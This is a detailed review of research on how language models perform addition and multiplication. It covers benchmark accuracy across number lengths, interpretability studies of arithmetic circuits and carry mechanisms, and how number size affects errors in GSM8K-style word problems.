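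An experiment on dividing problems into parts supports this reading. If the risk of error were the same at every step, dividing a long problem would make no difference, because the total number of steps stays the same. Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply Pauli strings, which are sequences of symbols from quantum physics that combine position by position. The length at which it got half the problems right rose from about 80 positions to 136 when it handled each problem in two parts, and to 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes when recombining correct parts, which cancelled out much of the gain.

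The models' addition therefore resembles a procedure carried out with errors, but the errors depend on the total length and on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. The letter task also gives reason to doubt that the models can reliably carry out any simple procedure. It is simpler than addition, because it has no carries and each letter can be replaced without looking at the others, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to half at 21 letters, compared with 344 digits in addition. The model's skill seems specific to arithmetic, which is far more common in training text than replacing letters. Part of the gap may also come from tokenizers, which can split a string of letters irregularly.

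### Swapping the numbers

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, looked for behaviour inconsistent with following the rules of addition. They generated 100,000 addition problems using numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. In their standard prompt, they asked for a step-by-step solution and provided no tools.

A system that has learned the rule for addition should add B + A as reliably as A + B. Without random sampling of tokens, Qwen2.5-7B got A + B right but B + A wrong in 7,442 of 50,000 pairs (15%). The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models did so in 24% and 27% of pairs. Yan and colleagues regard such failures as direct evidence that the models have not learned the rule.

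Ordinary errors are enough to explain most of these failures, however. Qwen2.5-7B had an overall accuracy of 83%. If its errors on the two orders were independent, it would get exactly one of them right in 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 28% of pairs. A person who knows how to add but often slips would also sometimes get 4,812 + 7,356 right and 7,356 + 4,812 wrong.

Repeated attempts are a better test, because random slips should not keep favouring the same order. Yan and colleagues turned on random sampling and asked for every sum ten times. For only 6 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B always got the sum right in one order and wrong in the other. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B did so for 1,771 pairs, or 3.5% of the total.

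Yan and colleagues also argue that accuracy should never rise with length if a model follows a fixed procedure. Many models did worse on numbers of four to six digits than on numbers of eight to ten. Qwen2.5-7B did not show that dip, but its accuracy also declined unevenly: it was 99% at 3 digits, 79% at both 9 and 13, 52% at 19 and 58% at 20. Qwen reads every digit as a separate token, so leftover digits in short tokens can't explain the unevenness. One possible reason is that some lengths are more common in its training data.

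### Letters in place of digits

Accuracy fell most when Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with letters. With u for 0, d for 1, a for 2 and so on, 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, described column addition and included two worked examples.

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
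| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | 99.2% | 56.0% |

These scores are from the latest version of the study and cover models released in 2024 and early 2025. The abstract reports accuracy on letters of 7.5% or less, but several models scored higher in the full results. The two models that scored highest on letters were both specially trained in extended reasoning.

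Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns of digits and have no abstract rule for addition. But the letter test requires more than addition. The model has to look up each single-letter sum in an unfamiliar table, for as many as 20 columns, without falling back on sums it already knows. Tokenizers may also merge several letters of a string like "dcce" into one token, which makes the columns hard to find. A person who adds well would probably make mistakes on this test too, or would translate the letters into digits first.

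Models scored much higher when translation was part of the task. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of symbols for the digits and asked them to solve sums of three to five digits. The symbols were separated by spaces, and the models could write out steps or reason before answering. When the symbols were meaningless strings such as "ahxa" and "rcxxy", GPT-4o answered correctly 94% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 96%, and both DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o1 100%. Yan and colleagues had measured 9.6% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The sums in the new test were much shorter, so the symbols' format alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, the high scores show that unfamiliar symbols alone don't prevent these models from adding.

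De Leeuw and colleagues then chose words as symbols, so that the sum read like a question. For example, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071. On short questions like this, accuracy fell to 40% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, 88% for DeepSeek-V3 and 94% for o1, though each score comes from only five sums, repeated ten times. GPT-4o made its errors even though it always recognized that it had to add. The numbers and the rule had not changed, so the meaning of the words must have interfered with the calculation or the translation.

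Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums. Its accuracy on digits rose from 83% to 97%, while accuracy on letters fell from 0.6% to zero. The extra training therefore helped only with digits. The model may have memorized regularities, or it may have learned a more reliable column procedure that works only on digit tokens.

### Multiplication

Adding two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes ten single-digit sums plus carries. Multiplying them takes 100 single-digit products, which must then be added. Accuracy should therefore fall faster with length for multiplication than for addition, and the 2026 studies found that it does.

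Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the difficulty of a multiplication problem as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36, this is 4 × 4 = 16. They tested the models without tools and fitted a curve to each model's results. The table shows the accuracy these curves predict for multiplying two numbers of equal length that contain no zeros.

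| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | 0% |

The curves are only approximate, but independent errors can't easily explain a fall this steep. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. If GPT-5.4 got 99.5% of the shorter problems right and each digit product had the same small chance of error, it should get about 98.6% of the longer ones right. The longer problems also need more additions, but far too few to bring the expected accuracy down to 1%.

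Tokenization does not seem to be the main cause of these errors. When Balter and colleagues spelled the numbers out in words, which changes the tokens completely, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o fell to half at almost the same difficulty as with digits. The models also read numbers correctly from images and recordings more than 99% of the time, even when they failed to multiply them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. It made no mistakes in the range covered by the table, so the researchers gave it harder problems. Its accuracy began to fall only when it multiplied ten-digit numbers, at around 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour on a set of problems that they finished in minutes. This suggests that it worked through the calculations at length, while the others answered more or less directly.

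Models also do worse on longer numbers when they can't write out their reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications when told to give "just the number", but even the leading models can't do five-digit multiplication this way.

Newer models have done better in less controlled conditions. In an informal test called *LLM Mental Math*, updated on June 15, 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, no model had solved that problem. The newer models probably reasoned before they answered, since models do poorly on five-digit numbers without reasoning. The test also used numbers with simple patterns, such as 12,345 and 123,456, and some of their products may occur in training text. A random sample of nine-digit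 numbers would be a stronger test. None of these studies includes the leading models released in autumn 2026.

#### Right size, wrong digits

A high score on long multiplications can also reflect approximate answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) required seven older or smaller models to solve multiplications step by step, and accepted any answer within 0.5% of the correct one. An answer to an eight-digit multiplication could therefore pass with only its first few digits right. Under this grading, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% on numbers of up to eight digits, but all seven models scored zero at 15 digits.

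*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) examined the wrong answers of small open models. The models had to complete prompts of the form "23 × 47 =" in at most ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. Accuracy fell quickly even on short numbers. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of problems right when multiplying two two-digit numbers, 2.6% with two three-digit numbers, and 0.8% with a three-digit and a four-digit number.

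The wrong answers were often close to the right ones. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. In the highest columns of the longest products, by contrast, most wrong digits were off by exactly one and so had the wrong parity.

Such answers look more like the result of several heuristics than of long multiplication with slips. The model seems to estimate the product's size and work out whether a digit is odd or even separately, without always determining the digit itself. A slip in long multiplication, such as 7 × 8 = 54 or a forgotten carry, would not tend to preserve whether the tens digit is odd or even. Errors in addition cluster at borderline carries, but Bolton and colleagues found no sign of this in multiplication. The odd-even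 pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models they tested. Those models may rely on other heuristics, or they may have been too inaccurate for a pattern to show.

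## What do language models compute internally when they add?

Wrong answers are only indirect evidence of how a model adds, but researchers who have a model's parameters can examine the calculation itself. So far they have done this mainly in open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models, and mainly with numbers below 1,000.

### How researchers find a circuit

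A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular computation. Researchers usually find circuits by activation patching, which copies part of the network's activity on one prompt into its run on another. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "226 - 68 =" (answer 158) and on unrelated ones such as "21 + 17 =" (answer 38). They then reran the first prompt, replacing one component's output with its output from the second. If this makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component matters for the calculation.

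Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights. Few of the model's heads mattered, and three were important for all four arithmetic operations. One copied the first number to the position of the equals sign, one copied the operator, and one copied the second number. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer at the equals sign. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

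To check that they had found the whole circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values, then measured how much of the model's performance survived:

(s_circuit − s_none) / (s_full − s_none).

Here s is the score of the correct answer relative to that of the highest-scoring token. It equals s_full in the intact model, s_circuit when only the circuit works normally, and s_none when averages replace every component's activity. The result averaged 0.96 across the four operations, so the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance. This figure covers only problems that the intact model solves correctly, and it uses the answer's score as a stand-in for accuracy.

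### Following 226 − 68

Each feed-forward layer has thousands of units, called neurons, but about 200 of them (1.5%) in each later layer were enough for the circuit to work. To find out what each of these neurons does, Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activity for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. They then compared the problems that activated it most with the problems that a simple rule, or heuristic, would pick out. If the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, they counted the neuron as an instance of that heuristic. They found that 91% of these neurons fit at least one heuristic.

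Some heuristics concern the range of a number or of the result. Others concern remainders, such as whether a number is even, or digit patterns, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. For 226 − 68, neurons in the first layer respond to 226 being greater than 100 and to 68 ending in 8. Later neurons, including the one that favours results between 150 and 180, combine such information. Each later neuron also supports many wrong answers, but 158 gets the most support overall.

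Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems to which it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The loss was only partial because several heuristics support the same answer and because some neurons do not respond to every problem that fits their pattern. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other heuristic neurons.

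The heuristics also appear early in training. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia 6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest at which it did well at arithmetic, to step 143,000. Heuristic neurons already explained most of the model's accuracy at step 23,000, and the researchers found no sign of a different mechanism that the heuristics later replaced.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models add using a "bag of heuristics", many small memorized rules that work together, rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. They caution that people chose the categories of heuristic, and that models with one token per digit might work differently. Their classification also leaves open whether the rules belong to a larger system. For example, a neuron that responds to numbers ending in a particular digit looks like an isolated rule on its own, but may look like part of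 a method for adding last digits when examined with the neurons for other digits.

### Numbers on circles

The idea that networks add in this more systematic way comes from work on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. With 12 hours, 8 + 6 = 2. Small transformers trained on this task can show "grokking": they learn the training examples first, and their accuracy on other examples jumps only much later. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 how a one-layer transformer solved the task after such a jump. It represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is an angle of 240° and 6 an angle of 180°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can compute the result from the sines and cosines of the two angles, because

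cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, warn against taking the word "algorithm" too literally. The network approximates these equations with learned weights, and unlike a program that implements them, it does not work for other moduli. Modular addition also can't test value generalization in the usual way, because the modulus sets a fixed range and no values lie outside it.

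Maltoni and Ferrara trained a small transformer on ordinary addition of binary numbers from 0 to 127. After fewer than 50 passes over three quarters of all sums, it solved the remaining quarter almost perfectly. When they replaced the answers with random ones, so that only memorization could work, the network still got only 88% of the training examples correct after 1,000 passes. The network evidently found computing sums easier than memorizing answers. But all the held-back sums used numbers from the training range, so the experiment did not test addition of larger numbers.

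In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) also found circular patterns in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260, each of which is a single token. The model used Fourier features, which are components that rise and fall at regular intervals along the number line. For 15 + 93 = 108, one layer made all even numbers more likely, and another did the same for numbers ending in 8. Most feed-forward layers also made numbers close to 108 more likely. In the middle of the network, the most likely answer was often within 10 of the right one but seldom exactly right.

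Zhou and colleagues then removed either the slow waves, which indicate rough size, or the fast ones, which indicate remainders.

| Removed | From | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | | 99.7% |
| slow waves | feed-forward layers | 35.9% |
| slow waves | attention and feed-forward layers | 5.9% |
| fast waves | attention layers | 78.4% |
| fast waves | attention and feed-forward layers | 27.1% |

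The errors fit this division of labour. Removing slow waves from the feed-forward layers left answers off by 10, 50 or 100 but with the right last digit, while removing fast waves from the attention layers left them off by less than 6. The Fourier features came from pretraining. The same network trained only on addition had no such features. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2 small, reached 54% accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100% when it started with the number vectors of a pretrained model.

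### From circles to a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined a number's size and remainders in a single shape. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They describe each number a by nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalized helix because a point that moves around a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix.

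In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices of the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer token. To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activity at the last position with values calculated from the sum's helix formula. At some layers, this nine-number description preserved more of the model's performance than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

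In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", the researchers could not isolate the step in which the network combines the helices that represent the two numbers, though they suspect that it uses trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. The researchers accept that the helix method may be one of several that a model uses at once.

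Models differ less in how they represent numbers than in how they calculate. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the number vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a sum such as 36 + 59 = 95, one path through the network estimates the size of the answer and a parallel path computes the last digit. Their method, described by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a component that is easier to interpret and trained to imitate them. The paths therefore run through an imitation of the model, which may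 differ from the original.

### The same neurons for months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces, down to individual neurons, how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle and could have found the answer by moving six places around it.

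Feucht and colleagues used patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into another, to show that the model answers questions about months by first computing an ordinary sum. When they copied activity from "6+8=" into any question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activity from a month question with the same sum into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14. Even for questions that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, the copied activity produced the right sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly and made its error when converting the sum into a month.

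In layer 18, 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) perform most of this computation for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced accuracy only to 86%, mostly because of errors when both numbers were large. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4 = 22, each group computes where 22 lies on a circle with that group's period.

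The circle for odd and even numbers may be useful because it separates neighbouring numbers clearly. The circle with period 100 has a separate place for every number up to 100, but *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same research by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that large circles are imprecise. Neighbours such as 16 and 17 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for odd and even sums, probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours.

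### Do remainders and a rough size make an algorithm?

For 15 + 93, the last digits are 5 and 3, so the answer ends in 8. A rough estimate of the size, anywhere between 103 and 113, is then enough to pick out 108 as the closest number ending in 8. The even-number circle and the circle with period 5 only make the last digit more reliable. In principle they add no information, since an even number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8.

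One could write this as a short program that works out the last digit, estimates the sum, and chooses the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. The program gives the right answer for numbers of any size, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. This gets harder as the numbers grow. For 4,812 + 7,356 = 12,168, an error of 5 is about 0.04% of the answer. For 20-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be right in almost every digit, so producing it would be nearly as hard as the original problem. Working out the last two digits as well would raise the permitted error to 50, which helps only a little.

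The periods that Feucht and colleagues found have the same limit. All of them divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle, and another part of the model has to supply the hundreds digit. When the researchers transferred activity from the month question into an addition problem, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14. They suggest that the model never represents the hundreds digit when answering month questions, because those sums are always small.

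Kantamneni and Tegmark regard their results as "striking evidence" that models trained on general text learn mathematical algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features part of a more complicated mechanism. This disagreement is partly about description, because a neuron that promotes results ending in 8 can count either as a heuristic or as part of a circle with period 10. The more substantial question is whether the network treats all numbers alike. The 28 shared neurons suggest that it largely does, at least for small sums. Its treatment seems imperfect, though, because some neurons don't respond to every problem they should.

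Even the procedure in the more favourable account isn't general, because a network with fixed precision can't keep its estimate within 5 of the right answer as numbers grow without limit. The school method avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate the whole sum.

### Looking ahead for the carry

Models that write one digit per token have to predict carries from columns they have not yet reached. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained on addition splits the problem into parallel streams, one for each digit, and uses different methods for different digit positions. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports that a one-layer model of this kind fails on rare sums such as 77,778 + 22,222 = 100,000, where a carry runs through every column.

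Larger models seem to have a milder form of this weakness. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that these models look only one column ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 293, a model adds 1 and 2, then checks the tens. Since 4 + 9 = 13, it carries 1 and writes 4. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units. A model that looks only at the tens has to guess between 3 and 4.

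Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B both use one token per digit. While they were producing the first digit of a three-digit answer, probes could recover the last digit at most 24% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The models usually got the first digit right unless the tens digits added up to 9. In that case they often got it wrong, whether the units produced a carry (246 + 155 = 401) or not (256 + 142 = 398).

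Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% that Gemma scored without a worked example in its prompt. However, they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, the tens add up to 9 in 10% of sums, so a heuristic that guesses in those cases should get the first digit right about 95% of the time. With one worked example, Gemma scored 98.0% and Mistral 97.5%. The models therefore seem to use a little more information about the units than a one-column lookahead allows. Their particular difficulty with nines is still good evidence that they do not look ahead reliably.

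Adding more numbers makes the problem worse, because the carry can be larger than 1. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, and it is undecided when the digits in the next column sum to 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29. In line with this, the models' accuracy fell steeply as the number of addends increased.

### The carry as a continuous quantity

Models do slightly better than a strict lookahead would, and a noisy estimate based on all the digits to the right would explain why. *The Shape of Addition* examined Qwen3-4B as it added three 10-digit numbers, one digit at a time. It defines a column's "carry potential" as the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the digit sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding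 down gives the true carry, 1.

The model's internal activity changes smoothly with this potential. The researchers suggest that the model estimates it with some random error and then rounds, so most mistakes occur when the true value is close to a whole number. For 147 + 255, the potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and for 256 + 142 it is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. Only the first sum needs a carry, but a small error in the estimate is enough to confuse the two.

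This account also fits the carry errors that leading models make on sums of up to 100 digits. A noisy estimate can explain why a model would fail to carry when two digits add up to exactly 10, because the potential is then at or just above 1 and a small error can put the estimate below 1. A strict one-column lookahead can't explain this failure, because that column produces a carry whatever digits are to its right.

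When the model was about to make such an error, probes could often read both the wrong digit and the correct one from the same internal vector. The researchers used this to correct some answers as the model wrote them, by checking whether the column's digit sum was consistent with the carry potential.

The lookahead and the carry potential don't depend on the size of the numbers, because each column needs the same few digits and columns far to the right hardly affect the estimate. If a model could always find the right columns, it could apply the same mechanism to longer numbers, with a small risk of error in each column. This mechanism is closer to the school method than any other that researchers have found inside language models.

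### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Models also become less accurate near a threshold when they compare quantities, but noise in a single estimate does not explain this well. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model with a general procedure would convert both quantities to the same unit and compare them.

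When Qwen3-4B compared metric lengths, the true difference on a logarithmic scale explained 69% of the variation in how strongly it preferred one answer. Two simpler cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. For pairs of nearly equal length, these two cues still explained 76%, while the true difference explained 2%, partly because it hardly varies among such pairs. That lack of variation doesn't explain why the simple cues predict so well. Changing the model's internal representation of the differences in number and unit also shifted its answers more effectively than changing the alternative representations.

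In the example, 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit, so the cues conflict. Each cue covers only part of what the task requires, but both apply to numbers of any size, so these errors don't come from numbers falling outside the training range.

### Tracing longer numbers through the layers

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used probes to follow addition through the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. By about layer 19, probes could detect almost perfectly whether each column of a three-digit sum produced a carry, and could also identify the sum. They could identify the individual digits of the answer reliably only after about layer 25. The correct token first became the most likely between layers 23 and 31.

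Yan takes this order as evidence of structured computation. It does not establish that the model finds the whole sum before its digits, because the two tests were not equally hard. The probes for the sum only had to distinguish ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. Being able to read a carry from the model also does not prove that the model uses carries.

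Most of these tests used three-digit numbers, which are single tokens in Llama 3. Yan, however, trained a probe on two-digit numbers to tell whether the first number was larger than, smaller than or equal to the second, then tested it on four-digit numbers, which take two tokens. The probe was almost 100% accurate by layer 14. The model evidently represents how the two numbers compare in a similar way at both lengths, but this result doesn't show how it calculates the answer.

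*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) tested whether the circuit for addition changes with the length of the numbers. Sun and colleagues used activation patching on Gemma 2 2B for all 64 combinations of lengths from one to eight digits. The important attention heads formed one pattern when both numbers had the same length, another when one number had a single digit, and a third for all other combinations. The researchers call the changes between these groups "algorithmic phase transitions" and argue that a model with a general rule for addition would not show them.

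Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. The groups depend on how the lengths of the two numbers compare, so lengthening both numbers equally does not by itself put a problem in a new group. The researchers also patched only attention heads, because they assumed that feed-forward layers mainly retrieve facts. But in the models studied by Nikankin and colleagues and by Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads mostly moved the numbers into place and feed-forward layers did most of the calculating. Gemma may therefore use different heads to find the digits in problems from different groups and still add them in the same way.

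### Why single-token numbers can't settle the question

The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found cannot be tested on single-token numbers outside Llama 3's training range, because every number with its own token was in that range. Llama 3 has no token for 1,500, for example. Štefánik and colleagues showed that probes can read numbers withheld from the probes' own training, but those numbers had appeared many times in the language models' training data.

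GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, even though the numbers on either side are single tokens. This suggests to Kantamneni and Tegmark that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. They fitted their helix only to numbers from 0 to 99.

A mechanism for adding single tokens is not enough for longer numbers. Llama 3 splits 4,812 into 481 and 2, and 7,356 into 735 and 6. Adding the first tokens gives 1,216, but the answer, 12,168, begins with the token 121, so the model has to shift the digits as well as add them. The sum 123,456 + 234,567 = 358,023 is easier because the answer's tokens line up with those of the inputs. The model can add 123 and 234, then add 1 because 456 + 567 exceeds 999.

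In that case, heuristics for numbers below 1,000 could play the same part as memorized facts such as 7 + 8 = 15 in the school method. People who memorize those facts can still follow a general procedure for adding long numbers. A model could likewise use a bag of heuristics within each token and a general procedure across tokens, but the heuristics are not evidence that it does. To find out, researchers would have to trace the carry from one token to the next and check whether the same circuit handles it as the numbers get longer. The main experiments on lookahead and carry potential kept the length of the numbers fixed. Sun and colleagues varied it but traced only attention heads.

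## Does a model still choose the right steps when the numbers in a word problem grow?

To solve a word problem, a model has to work out from the text which operations to carry out and on which numbers, whereas a bare sum such as 4,812 + 7,356 states the operation. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder but don't change which steps are right. A model with a general procedure should therefore choose the same steps for large numbers as for small ones, even if it makes more arithmetic mistakes.

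GSM8K, a popular benchmark of about 8,500 school maths problems, includes one about a dance teacher. Judy teaches 5 classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who pay $15 each, and the question is how much Judy makes in a week. The answer is

(5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = 7,425.

Now suppose Judy teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday, with 25 students per class paying $35 each. The same four operations give

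(5 × 3,124,213 + 7,832,129) × 25 × 35 = 20,521,544,750.

A score based only on final answers can't show whether a model chose the wrong steps or made a mistake carrying them out. If the model chooses the right steps with probability q and then gets each of k operations right with probability a, its accuracy is q · a^k. With q at 95% and four operations, lowering a from 99.9% to 98% lowers accuracy from about 95% to about 88%, even though the model chooses its steps equally well.

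### Grading the steps separately

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the two kinds of error separately. Their tool, GSM-Ranges, takes 100 GSM8K questions whose numbers all have one or two digits and whose solutions need no division or fractions. It replaces the numbers at six levels. Level 1 keeps the number of digits the same. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each later level multiplies that range by ten, so level 6 runs from 1 million to 10 million. Where the answer is a product, the tool enlarges only one side of the multiplication, which is why Judy's class size and fee stayed small.

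Each level has 5,000 problems, with 50 variants of each question. Nine models solved them step by step, without worked examples in the prompt. For each wrong answer, the researchers had GPT-4o translate the model's written solution into a Python program that follows the same steps but does the arithmetic correctly. If the program's result is right, the model chose the right steps and only miscalculated or miscopied a number. If the result is still wrong, the solution counts as a logical error.

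GPT-4o graded the solutions using a list of the numbers in each question but not the question itself, because it tended to correct faulty reasoning when given the full text. Shrestha and colleagues checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 197. Agreement was high overall, but 200 solutions spread over six levels of number size are too few to show whether GPT-4o grades less accurately on the largest numbers.

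| Model | Logical errors, level 1 | Logical errors, level 6 | Other errors, level 1 | Other errors, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1% | 19.1% | 4.1% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.3% | 43.3% | 9.3% | 42.0% |
| Mathstral 7B | 9.0% | 14.8% | 2.0% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
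| Phi-3 Mini | 7.7% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The last row comes from a smaller test of OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. The test had only 100 problems per level, so a difference of one or two points means little.

Logical errors rose by 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and by 4 to 11 points for the other small models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hardly changed for GPT-4o. Most of the errors that the nine main models added between levels 1 and 6 were arithmetic, and only 4% to 30% were logical, depending on the model. These logical shares are probably too high, because a solution with both kinds of mistake counts as a logical error.

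The logical errors followed no single pattern. In one problem, Laurel gets 8,852,986 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 5,309,889 from her mother. A model doubled the first number correctly and added the mother's gift, but left the friend's outfits out of the total. In another problem, Finn sees 9,360,266 tadpoles, then 7,180,820 more come out of hiding and 12,947,038 hide under a rock. The model added the last number instead of subtracting it. Some of these mistakes also occurred at level 1, but less often.

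In all nine models, logical errors increased more between levels 1 and 3 than between levels 3 and 6, even though the numbers grow a thousandfold over the second interval. If the length of the numbers alone caused the errors, there would be no obvious reason for the increase to slow.

#### Can the models find the right steps at all?

Four of the small models also attempted 100 problems per level repeatedly, with randomly sampled tokens. On a single attempt, Gemma 2 2B produced the right steps for 74 problems at level 1 and 59 at level 6. With 48 attempts per problem, it produced them at least once for 92 problems at level 1 and 94 at level 6. The gap between the two levels after 48 attempts was at most two problems for all four models.

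The models had therefore not lost the ability to produce the right steps. But the test required only one success in 48 attempts, and a model that chose the right steps just 5% of the time would pass it in 91% of cases. The result is consistent with a model that chooses the right steps unreliably, and even less reliably when the numbers are unusual.

Large numbers also make these stories absurd. In one problem, Mary is 1,922,674 years younger than Joan. A model that relies on plausibility to interpret text could misread that sentence even if its training problems included numbers that large. GSM-Ranges therefore can't show whether errors come from implausible stories or from numbers outside the training range. Problems about populations or national budgets, where numbers in the millions are normal, would separate the two explanations.

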